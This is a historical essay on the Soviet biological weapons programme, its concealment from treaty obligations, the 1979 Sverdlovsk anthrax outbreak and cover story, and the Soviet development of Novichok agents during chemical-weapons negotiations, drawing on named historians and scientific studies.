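The lost complaints procedure would not have got an inspector into a Soviet laboratory. The loss of the research ban probably mattered more. Without the ban, a scientist who altered a dangerous microbe could claim to be doing permitted research, and an accuser would have to prove what the research was for. But a research ban that nobody checked would not have stopped a government prepared to break the rest of the treaty.

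The UN General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December 1971. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in early 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons.

### Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and the decision of 1971

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for their 2012 history. Nearly all the scientists credited the expansion mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Western biologists were learning to move genes between organisms and that Soviet biologists were far behind. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal. Several former colleagues said that weapons did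 not interest him and that he wanted the money and influence.

In 1971, Ovchinnikov and three other scientists sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing for weapons based on the new genetics, according to slides by Leitenberg published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik, who knew of the memorandum only at second hand, attributed it to Ovchinnikov alone and dated it to 1970 or early 1971.

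The scientists needed a military supporter and found one in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War. Since 1954 he had headed the General Staff directorate that dealt with biological weapons. Some officers in the Defence Ministry wanted to close his programme because it was not solving any military problems, and genetic engineering gave him an argument for keeping it. The General Staff replaced his directorate with a new one, the 15th, to run the enlarged programme, and Smirnov led it until he retired in 1985.

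Leitenberg says the Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971, within weeks of the UN vote. Zilinskas places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971 and thinks Brezhnev's Politburo left it largely to the General Staff. These accounts are compatible if the party leaders approved what the military and the academicians had already arranged. A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which began work in 1974. A second edict that year promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so Ovchinnikov got money for civilian science as well.

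The evidence for this history varies a great deal in quality:

| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union had an offensive programme while it belonged to the convention | President Boris Yeltsin's public admission in 1992; party documents from 1986 to 1992 |
| Joint decrees of the party and government in 1973, 1981 and 1985 directed the work | A published interview with a Russian institute director, who called it "biosecurity" |
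| The leadership approved the expansion by the end of 1971 | Historians' reconstruction; Russia still classifies the decision |
| A scientists' memorandum persuaded the leadership | Interviews, mostly at second hand |
| Smirnov told doubters that the Americans were still making biological weapons | Zilinskas's inference from Smirnov's position and from Soviet intelligence practice |
| The General Staff had particular wars in mind for the weapons | What civilian scientists had picked up from military colleagues |

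According to CISSM, the Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic about the decision, despite the size of the programme, and partly carried on with its older methods. All the weapons the ministry had in stock in 1990 used microbes that had not been genetically modified.

### The size of the programme

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a large military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Defence Ministry had three institutes. Biopreparat had five main institutes and plants and about 40 smaller facilities. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of crops and livestock. The Ministry of Health and four institutes of the Academy of Sciences also contributed. Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, later called Vector, employed 4,200 people. The expanded programme ran for about twenty years, and Yeltsin admitted that it had continued until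 March 1992.

### The layers of concealment

Biopreparat's official identity was the first layer of concealment. On paper it belonged to the state administration for the microbiological industry, which made medicines, dietary supplements and protein, but in practice it reported to the 15th Directorate. The Soviet Union had a large industry of this kind, so more institutes and factories did not look out of place. Biopreparat's institutes used post office box numbers instead of addresses.

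Some of Biopreparat's work was civilian. CISSM puts the share at about 15 percent and says the work served as cover. Staff could tell their neighbours about it without lying, and visitors could have been shown it.

The equipment was dual-use. The plant at Pokrov had fermenters and rows of incubators for fertilised eggs, which vaccine makers also use. Article I of the convention bans having a microbe only when there is no peaceful reason to have that type in that quantity, so an inspector would have had to work out what the plant was for.

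Mobilisation capacity, meaning plants that were ready to start production on order, made this harder still. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants and estimates that, within a year of an order, they could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent. The military kept some weapons in peacetime, but with these plants on standby it did not need a wartime stockpile, which spies might have found and which would have been plainly illegal. The legal status of an idle plant was much less clear, because the convention forbids equipment designed to use biological agents as weapons but doesn't mention equipment for growing them.

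The institutes kept secrets from their own staff as elaborately as from foreigners. Staff learned one of three versions of what their institute did. Under the "open legend" it did civilian research. Under the "closed legend" it secretly developed defences against biological attack, and many employees must have accepted this as the reason for the guards and locked doors. Only people with the special "F" clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. According to CISSM, 30 of Vector's 4,200 employees had it. Two KGB departments in each institute kept the records and controlled all communications.

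The authorities also restricted what people knew about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that it had entered into force but did not print Articles I and II, which contain the main prohibitions. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the convention, but their superiors told them that the Americans were violating it. Those at Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them about it. They had an obvious reason to claim ignorance, and Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

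Most diplomats did not know about the programme either. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry nearly broke the secrecy when it circulated a draft resolution to 15 people, proposing that Moscow exchange some information with the Americans about biological weapons and the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. According to documents that Hoffman obtained, the Defence Minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all previous Soviet statements. Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov withdrew the wording the next day. Two members of the Central Committee staff, one of them Vitaly Katayev, still complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information.

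The separation did not extend to the very top of the ministry. CISSM cites Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected, on Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's dealings with the Defence Ministry, and concludes that Moscow joined the convention as a purely cynical deception.

### What Moscow declared, and what it left out

In 1986 members of the convention agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1987 they worked out the details. Each member had to send the United Nations a list of every research centre that had a maximum containment laboratory, the type built for the most dangerous microbes. The list also had to include centres that specialised in biological defence and had a laboratory of the next safety level down. Members also had to report unusual outbreaks of disease. They did not have to list factories, so the rules did not cover the standby plants.

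The first Soviet report to the United Nations, in October 1987, named two military institutes, which it said worked on biological defence, according to the US State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), a cable to the embassy in Moscow. One institute was in Leningrad, and the other had branches in Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. The four branch locations match Zilinskas's list of the Defence Ministry's main offensive sites in the 1980s. The Soviet Union had therefore told the United Nations where its military biological weapons programme was, but lied about what it did there.

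Meselson and colleagues add that the Soviet Union declared eight civilian centres with maximum containment laboratories, but do not name the centres. The Soviet Union voluntarily included Sverdlovsk, which it said had no containment laboratories, and supplied references to twenty years of scientific papers by staff of the military institutes. It omitted the offensive purpose of the work, the weapons already in stock and the production plants. In its reports throughout the Gorbachev years, it maintained that it had only a defensive programme.

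American officials called the report "constructive" and asked for more detail. The Soviet Union had given street addresses, but the Americans wanted maps. Above all, they wanted to know whether the Sverdlovsk branch was in the military compound they suspected of causing the anthrax outbreak. The Soviet Union replied in August 1988 and corrected its reply that December.

The Soviet government also complained about American reporting. According to a cable from Moscow released by the US State Department, a Soviet diplomat named Smidovich praised his government's "conscientious fulfillment" of its reporting duties, said that the American data did not reflect the true scope of the Pentagon's research, and asked for details of its contractors. Washington replied in the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) that it would consider sharing more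 if Moscow did the same, and suggested starting with lists of published papers. Such lists would have been a weak test, since the Soviet institutes already published their harmless work. The offer also put the two countries on an equal footing, although the United States had closed its weapons programme and the Soviet Union had not.

Scientific exchanges had the same weakness. On 6 October 1989 American and Soviet scientists met at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss biological arms control (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Ovchinnikov had once directed the institute, and its present director has since said that it was one of five Academy institutes that carried out the work under the secret decrees. The next day the Americans visited the military institute in Leningrad that Moscow had declared. Pasechnik, who ran an undeclared part of the programme at a Biopreparat institute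 in the same city, defected later that month.

### Why the Soviet Union did it

The scientists' need for money best explains the timing of the expansion. It began just as genetic engineering was becoming possible, and the people who proposed it would run the new laboratories. Soviet science depended on the party for funds, and biologists who wanted to catch up after the Lysenko years knew that ministers would pay for weapons. But the need for money does not explain why the state also built factories, test ranges and filling lines for bombs, which geneticists did not need.

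The military had to see some use for these weapons. The General Staff believed around 1970 that the United States was ahead in most strategic weapons, and it tended to copy whatever it thought the Americans were developing. It also faced a large and hostile China, with which Soviet troops had fought border battles in 1969. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists whom the weapons were meant to be used against, many said China. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a news report on the two men's history, describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with plagues that would kill the survivors. Zilinskas treats this as one of several possible uses. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, and the weapons the Soviet Union did have could reach no part of the mainland United States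 except Alaska. He concludes that the targets must have been Europe and China. He also asks whether there was ever a coherent plan, and suggests that the programme may have run out of control.

It is hard to tell how many Soviet officials sincerely believed that the Americans were still making biological weapons. American and foreign journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the Minister of Health, toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had hardly begun, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued, but never showed them any evidence. The usual story was that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and private companies, a claim that would have been very difficult to disprove.

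American publications made the story easier to believe. In 1970 a US Army journal for senior officers printed an article on the possibility of weapons that would harm only particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would have meant that the state approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks that Soviet officers read it that way. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals claimed in an American magazine that the Pentagon had long been working on "genetic weapons", and cited the Pentagon's published budget documents.

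But fear of an American programme cannot be the whole explanation. A government that wanted only to protect itself could have spent its money on vaccines, detectors and masks, all of which the convention allows, or stayed out of the convention. Moscow may also have seen an opportunity in Nixon's decision, since a weapon would be more valuable once the other side had given it up and stopped preparing for it. Zilinskas points out that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so the Soviet leaders gave up deterrence in return for surprise. He also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the Soviet decision.

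### The false reports from American double agents

Meanwhile, the United States had been telling Soviet intelligence that the American side was cheating. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents to pass Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons, in order to mislead Soviet weapons scientists about which warfare agents the United States had chosen. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who secretly worked for the Americans.

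After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the operation should have ended or changed. Instead, the double agents now claimed that the United States was keeping a secret offensive biological programme. The FBI and the Army had not told the rest of the government what they were doing. In 1971, according to CISSM, the FBI described the operation to a group of State Department officials, one of whom alerted the National Security Council. The operation stopped by the middle of that year. CISSM leaves open whether the double agents just stopped sending messages or sent a last one to explain the change. American officials looked into the operation again two decades later, after a remark by Pasechnik, and the CIA then studied what Moscow had believed after 1969.

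In *Polyakov's Run*, the diplomat and historian Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The main reason to think so is that the false reports reached Moscow in 1970 and 1971, when the Soviet leadership was deciding whether to expand its own programme. They also gave Smirnov's side the evidence it wanted.

Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of the reports. Neither the party documents nor any account of the scientists' memorandum mentions them. Soviet intelligence never identified a site in the United States for the supposed programme.

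This evidence does not fully support his conclusion. The party documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they would be unlikely to mention an agent's report from 1970. The GRU would have told very few people about such a source, and probably no biologists. The operation also meant that some of the Soviet intelligence chiefs' own secret sources were telling them the American programme was continuing, which casts doubt on Zilinskas's view that they must have known it was over.

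Still, Leitenberg is probably right that the reports did not cause the expansion. Ovchinnikov had his own reasons for proposing it, and the GRU regularly exaggerated American strength on its own. The reports may have made it easier to win over doubters in the General Staff, but only the closed Russian archives could show whether they did. They certainly did not help Washington, because two American agencies had secretly told Moscow that the country's public renunciation of biological weapons was a lie.

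### Did the treaty help the programme?

The convention helped the Soviet programme in some ways. It made the United States very unlikely to resume making biological weapons, which left Moscow with almost no rivals in the field. It also allowed defensive work, so Moscow had a respectable way to describe its military institutes, which it used in its reports to the United Nations and with its own staff.

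It is less clear that the treaty made Western governments stop looking. American intelligence already knew little about Soviet biological weapons in the 1960s, before the treaty existed. The British official who wrote to Meselson in 1969 already thought that the superpowers had no use for such weapons, and this belief may have reduced Western interest more than the convention did. Suspicion had returned by 1986. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* stated that year that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme in violation of the convention, but the Americans lacked proof and the treaty gave them no way to get it.

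The convention also made the programme harder to run. It was the reason for the extreme secrecy, which kept out most of the people who might have found a military use for the weapons, and it meant that a single well-placed defector could do great damage. These difficulties did not lead Moscow to give anything up. The Politburo began to discuss destroying its stocks of biological weapons in November 1986, eleven years after the convention came into force. By CISSM's account, it did so because separate talks on chemical weapons were likely to bring foreign inspectors into the country.

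## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and its cover story

In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, and most of them lived or worked downwind of a military laboratory. Officials blamed tainted meat and kept to that explanation for thirteen years. For part of that time, some of the best-qualified biologists in the West thought it was probably true.

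### The first ten days

The prologue to Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, describes how the city's doctors experienced the outbreak. On 4 April Yakov Klipnitzer, who ran Hospital No. 20, phoned Margarita Ilyenko at the smaller Hospital No. 24 to ask whether her patients were dying. Two people she had referred to him had died of what looked like severe pneumonia. More patients arrived with fever, coughs and chest pains. Some felt better after first aid, set off for home and collapsed in the street.

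On 10 April Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist, examined the body of a 37-year-old man who had been on reserve duty at an army base called Compound 32. She found infected lymph nodes and a red ring of bleeding around the brain. After going through the textbooks with her colleagues, she diagnosed anthrax.

Compound 19, next to Compound 32, was the Sverdlovsk branch of the Defence Ministry's biological institutes, where three shifts produced anthrax around the clock. By the usual account, maintenance workers removed a filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, but Hoffman considers the exact cause still unknown.

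Two senior doctors flew in from Moscow, the infectious disease specialist Vladimir Nikiforov and the deputy health minister Pyotr Burgasov. Burgasov had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s. On 12 April Nikiforov told a meeting of local doctors that he agreed with Abramova's diagnosis. Burgasov then declared that the source was contaminated meat from a village about 15 kilometres away, and nobody challenged him.

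The authorities acted partly as if they believed the contaminated meat explanation. They put up posters about uninspected meat and burned any they found at roadblocks. But fire brigades also washed buildings and trees near the military compounds, and workers laid asphalt on dirt streets, neither of which would protect people from contaminated meat.

### Who took the records and who kept them

The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records. Natalya Zenova, a Sverdlovsk journalist, collected what the doctors remembered. Her article for a Moscow weekly, *Military Secret* (Zenova, 1990), quotes the region's chief anaesthetist, who had asked the health department to find out whether the military was responsible. Half an hour later he heard that everything was fine with the military. Another doctor sat on the emergency commission. He and his colleagues compared a map of the patients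 with the wind directions and saw that the cases pointed to Compound 19. When they asked questions, visiting officials told them politely and firmly that they had better keep quiet.

Local doctors had worked out the essential answer in 1979, but they could neither publish it nor prove it. Evidence survived mostly through luck or stubbornness. Nobody asked Ilyenko for her notes, so she kept them at home. One family refused to hand over a death certificate that gave "bacterial pneumonia" as the cause. Most importantly, Abramova and her younger colleague Lev Grinberg kept notes on 42 autopsies, along with preserved tissue.

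### A false story with real animals in it

Rumours of a germ accident reached a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979, and the US government raised the matter with the Soviet government in March 1980. The Soviet news agency TASS replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying". Soviet medical and veterinary journals described an outbreak among livestock that had spread to people through meat.

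The fullest version of the cover story came in August 1986. Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk since at least 1983, and the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists a refusal as late as May 1986. Moscow then invited him to meet Burgasov, Nikiforov and two other doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson 1986) records what they told him.

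According to the Soviet doctors, a wet summer in 1978 had left farmers short of fodder, so officials let private livestock owners buy feed made from slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, near the city, failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch, which went on sale on 25 March 1979. Animals caught anthrax from it, and their owners slaughtered them without a vet's approval and sold the meat. The doctors said that 96 people fell ill as a result and 64 died, all from intestinal anthrax. Many of the patients worked at a ceramics factory that had received 15 carcasses, at least one of them infected, on 8 April.

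The account was convincing partly because it was an embarrassing admission of fault, though of a much smaller fault than the real one. The doctors said that the plant kept no record of sterilisation times and moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. They also blamed private farmers and the veterinary service.

Much of the background was also true. The region had recorded 156 outbreaks of animal anthrax between 1949 and 1978, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it in April 1979. Later research showed that the wind had most likely carried spores from Compound 19 to the animals as well as the people, so the accident itself had produced some of the best evidence for the cover story.

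Meselson's notes also contain two clues that the story was wrong. No two patients came from the same household, which is odd if families were sharing infected meat. In the autopsy photographs that Nikiforov showed him, the lymph nodes around the lungs were black and dead, but the doctors stressed that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged. Meselson wrote that he was not a specialist, and arranged for specialists to question the Soviet doctors later.

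### Why Western experts disagreed

American intelligence analysts had decided by early 1980 that spores had escaped from the military site. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), émigrés had reported an accident, and when analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the Defence Minister.

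The analysts were right about the main point but wrong about many details. Some reports described an explosion and a thousand or more deaths. The CIA thought soldiers had handled the outbreak almost alone, but civilian doctors had actually done so. It also struggled to explain why people kept dying for nearly two months, since experts believed that inhaled anthrax caused illness within days. It suggested that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the same release. If so, some of the victims should have had intestinal anthrax, but the CIA's sources reported no such cases.

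The CIA had asked Meselson to review its evidence, and this gap was one reason he doubted it. Most of the reports from Soviet doctors were also second-hand. An American professor working in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual, though by the Soviet doctors' account he arrived only in mid-April, after the worst was over. Meselson also had reason for distrust because the same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge he helped to discredit.

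The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, also found the Soviet account credible when he heard it in Moscow in October 1986. In a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, Lederberg (1986) called it "very likely to be true" and dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay. But he did not conclude that the Soviet Union was keeping its promises, and he advised Washington to stop relying on the outbreak as evidence and keep pressing the Soviets about their secret laboratories. He was wrong about the outbreak, but his advice was good because the case against the Soviet programme did not depend on the outbreak.

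In April 1988 two of the Soviet doctors presented their case, with autopsy material, in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson, who had arranged the visit, called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of anthrax. A secret CIA report the next month was subtitled "The Deception Continues" and criticised, among other things, the Soviet claim that more men than women had died because the head of the household got the largest helping of meat. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

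Meselson had given more weight to accounts from doctors who had treated the patients than from émigrés who had heard about them. That is normally sound, but here the state had taken the records and chosen which doctors could speak to foreigners. Some of those doctors may have believed what they said. Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk and interpreted at the 1986 meetings, later co-wrote both of the papers that disproved the meat story.

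### The decision to keep the story

By the end of 1989 the defector Vladimir Pasechnik was talking to the British, and Soviet officials had to decide what to say next about Sverdlovsk. A draft memorandum of 19 December, from the papers Hoffman obtained, mentions persistent questions from abroad and from Soviet citizens. It records that officials decided, after a high-level discussion, to keep blaming natural causes. It also hints that the military compound might have been involved.

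Under the Foreign Ministry's draft resolution of January 1990, Moscow would have told the West only that the accident was under investigation. Defence Minister Yazov blocked the draft. He answered on 10 January that there had been no accident at the compound, and Karpov apologetically called the draft's language "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

Yazov's other objection, that more openness would contradict earlier Soviet statements, shows why officials could not easily correct only this story. If they admitted that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, foreigners would ask why the compound had held so much of it. The officials of 1990 had considered a more open answer and rejected it, so they were not simply repeating the story they had inherited from 1979.

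The Soviet press was harder to control by then. In spring 1990 a colonel at Compound 19 told a regional newspaper that the site had never had an explosion. Zenova pointed out that his denial did not settle the matter, because the same article said the site filtered the air it discharged. She also checked the city's registry, which recorded the first deaths at Hospital No. 20 on 9 April, several days later than the doctors remember. The first warnings about livestock did not appear in local newspapers until 13 April.

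### What the bodies and the wind showed

Abramova, Grinberg, Yampolskaya and an American colleague published the autopsy evidence in March 1993 in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*. The paper explains how honest doctors could have mistaken the disease for anthrax of the gut. In 39 of the 42 bodies there was bleeding in the wall of the stomach or intestines, so the photographs that Nikiforov showed Meselson were probably genuine. But the characteristic damage was in the chest, and the bacteria had reached the gut through the blood. If people had swallowed the bacteria, the lymph nodes that drain the intestines should usually have been inflamed, but they were inflamed in only nine bodies.

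Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how his team reconstructed the outbreak without the confiscated files. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where each victim had been in early April.

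The team documented 77 patients, 66 who died and 11 who survived. They knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked. When they mapped where these people had probably been in the daytime, 57 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city and included the ceramics factory. Another three lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

Five men who lived and worked elsewhere helped date the exposure to Monday 2 April. They had attended reserve classes at Compound 32 that began that day, so they could not have been infected there any earlier. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that between those two dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It seldom blew that way again that month. Six villages where animals died of anthrax lay along the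 same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Long-neglected experiments on monkeys explained the late deaths by showing that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing illness. Counting from exposure on 2 April, the longest incubation in a fatal case was 43 days, so the second wave of cases from infected meat that the CIA had proposed was not needed to explain the late deaths. Meselson called the study "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

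Nobody has explained why there were no victims under 24. The death toll could also be higher than the study's count of 66, because the team did no interviews inside Compound 19. *The sepsis model*, a later medical review, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths. Although Soviet officials lied about the cause, their figure of 64 deaths was roughly accurate, and much closer than the early Western reports of a thousand.

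Experts also disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American intelligence had suggested up to ten kilograms, which would point to weapons production. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The estimate depends on how few spores can infect the most vulnerable people, which nobody knows well. The map of victims therefore could not show whether the work at Compound 19 was offensive.

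Some Sverdlovsk doctors had suspected a genetically engineered germ that singled out men of military age. Researchers have since used preserved tissue to test part of this idea. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, placed the strain in the anthrax family tree. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) then recovered most of its genome from two victims, as they report in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. They found an ordinary natural strain, closely related to a Russian vaccine strain, with no sign of genetic engineering or drug resistance.

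### Admission and renewed denial

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as President of Russia, he told President Bush privately that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the outbreak. On 4 April he signed a law promising better pensions to the victims' families, though by 2001 they had apparently not received the increase. On 27 May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". He said he had kept quiet for so long because nobody had asked him.

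Other officials soon contradicted him. That September, the chairman of the committee Yeltsin had created to oversee chemical and biological disarmament said he doubted the infection had come from the military site. He promised an investigation but had published no results by November 1994, when the American and Russian scientists published theirs.

Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Defence Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, denied the accident outright in a 1998 interview, which Wampler and Blanton reproduce. He said that nobody at the base had fallen ill, but the government's list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19. He also said that all the deaths from a single release would have occurred within two or three days, but the monkey experiments contradict this.

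He also argued that experts had found four different strains of anthrax, too many for one accident. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture of strains in their two specimens, though other victims might have carried one. Four strains would not rule out a laboratory leak, because a laboratory could have stored several. But they would conflict with the original cover story, since the Soviet doctors had told Meselson in 1986 that the feed, the meat and the victims all contained the same strain.

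In addition to blaming tainted meat, Yevstigneyev suggested that a brick factory had burned infected carcasses and spread the spores through its chimney. He also said he had once run a computer analysis in which sabotage meant to discredit the institute scored higher than an accident there or a natural epidemic.

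## Novichok: new nerve agents developed while their ban was negotiated

In the same years that biologists at Compound 19 were violating a treaty already in force, Soviet chemists developed new nerve agents that no treaty yet forbade them to make. According to Leitenberg's *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program*, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed states to produce and stockpile them. Soviet planners expected a wider ban, and there is fairly good evidence that they tried to design weapons its inspectors would not detect.

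### Foliant and the decree of March 1983

In May 1971 the party and government leadership approved a secret programme, code-named Foliant, to create a fourth generation of chemical weapons. The first three were the gases of the First World War and two families of nerve agent. The main institute, GosNIIOKhT, had about 3,500 staff in Moscow and 1,500 at a branch in Shikhany, a closed town near the Volga. Its chemists made hundreds of compounds. Only a handful reached acceptance trials, and according to Leitenberg the armed forces adopted one. The name Novichok, "newcomer", now refers to the whole group.

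American double agents began passing false reports to Moscow in the mid-1960s, several years before the Foliant programme was approved. Leitenberg mentions a possible link between the reports and the programme but does not claim to have shown one.

On 25 March 1983 a second secret decree ordered GosNIIOKhT to develop binary versions. A binary weapon keeps two relatively harmless substances in separate containers until they mix on the way to the target and form the poison. The United States was developing three such weapons, which Congress had debated openly for years. Moscow wanted to catch up but did not say so. According to Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who ran the Soviet Army's chemical weapons programme, had said publicly in 1982 that the Soviet Union would not answer the American binaries with its own.

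The historian Jonathan Tucker, whom Leitenberg quotes, gives a second reason for the secrecy. The Soviets wanted components that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals so they could evade the verification rules of a future treaty.

### How to evade a treaty that nobody has written yet

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few uses except as weapons, and the other two list chemicals that industry also needs. The schedules determine most of what a state must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely visit.

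The schedules did not exist in 1983, and negotiators agreed on them only by the end of 1991. But Soviet planners could safely guess that the schedules would list only agents other governments already knew about, since those governments could not propose a chemical they had never heard of. A new agent would therefore remain unlisted as long as it was secret.

Binary weapons offered another way around the ban. The poison would not exist until someone fired the weapon, so if the components were ordinary industrial chemicals, a factory could make them openly. Vil Mirzayanov, the chemist who later exposed the programme, wrote that such plants could easily pass as civilian. Arab News quotes him as saying that he and hundreds of other scientists took part in "a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons".

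Mirzayanov is the best-known witness to this intention, and he had fallen out with the institute's leaders before he spoke. Tucker's account agrees with his, but Leitenberg does not reproduce the wording of the decree. The binary part of the plan may have failed. Vladimir Uglev, who made some of the new agents, told the Russian investigative outlet Proekt that the chemists never managed to make a binary version of the most successful one. He said Kuntsevich admitted to him in 1995 that the programme's managers had deceived the Soviet leadership about it. Proekt's *The Secret Folio* (2018) also quotes Mirzayanov's description of a disappointing test of a binary bomb.

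If Uglev is right, Moscow never had the disguised weapon that the decree called for. It did have new agents that were not on any list, and it only needed to keep these secret, not disguise them.

### The diplomacy of the same years

In 1986 the Soviet Union built a closed institute at Nukus, in Uzbekistan, with a pilot plant for Novichok agents. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the country was ending all production of chemical weapons. (Leitenberg dates the speech to 10 April and NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview* dates it to 13 April.) That August Shevardnadze accepted mandatory short-notice inspections, which Moscow had long refused.

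On 3 and 4 October 1987 the Soviet Union showed 110 experts from 45 countries, and 55 journalists, around part of Shikhany. They saw real grenades, rockets, artillery shells and a missile warhead, most of which the negotiators already knew about. Shevardnadze wanted to demonstrate that the country had "nothing to hide", NTI writes, but the visitors did not see the agents that chemists had been developing in the same town since the 1970s.

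In December 1987 Moscow said it had no more than 50,000 tons of chemical agents. It later declared about 40,000. Western governments had estimated 300,000 or 400,000 tons, perhaps wrongly. Leitenberg relays a report that Gorbachev had large amounts buried or dumped at sea to bring the Soviet total closer to the American one. This would have been legal, since the CWC let states dispose of weapons unobserved before it came into force.

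Shevardnadze and James Baker signed a memorandum on chemical weapons in Wyoming in September 1989, at the same meeting where Shevardnadze gave way over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The two countries agreed to exchange data on their stocks and facilities and to check the data by visits. On 1 June 1990 Gorbachev and President Bush signed an accord to stop production and cut each side's stock to 5,000 tons. Neither agreement came fully into effect.

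Work on the new agents continued during the negotiations. A technical assignment for Foliant, dated 27 April 1990 and obtained by Proekt, shows that a munitions plant was taking part five weeks before the June accord. In April 1991 Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to Kuntsevich, GosNIIOKhT's director Viktor Petrunin and another general. Leitenberg says the prize was for developing Novichok agents and producing them in a pilot plant. Uglev says the winners had claimed credit for a binary weapon that did not exist.

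Gorbachev's 1987 announcement may have been true of large-scale production. The total amount of Novichok was small, with estimates ranging from 200 kilograms (Uglev) to 10 tons (Mirzayanov). But a listener would hardly have guessed from it that the country was still developing new chemical weapons and making them in pilot quantities.

### What was unlawful and what was only bad faith

Negotiators finished the CWC in September 1992. Russia signed it in January 1993 and ratified it in November 1997, several months after it came into force. The same secrecy therefore had a different legal status before Russia signed, between signing and ratification, and after ratification.

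| Period | What Moscow did | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1989 | Developed and tested new agents while negotiating a ban | Lawful |
| 1989 to 1992 | Continued the work and kept it out of the data exchange with Washington | Contrary to what it had signed, but the agreements were never fully in effect |
| 1993 to 1997 | Signed the CWC and kept the agents secret | A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose; whether secrecy alone does so is arguable |
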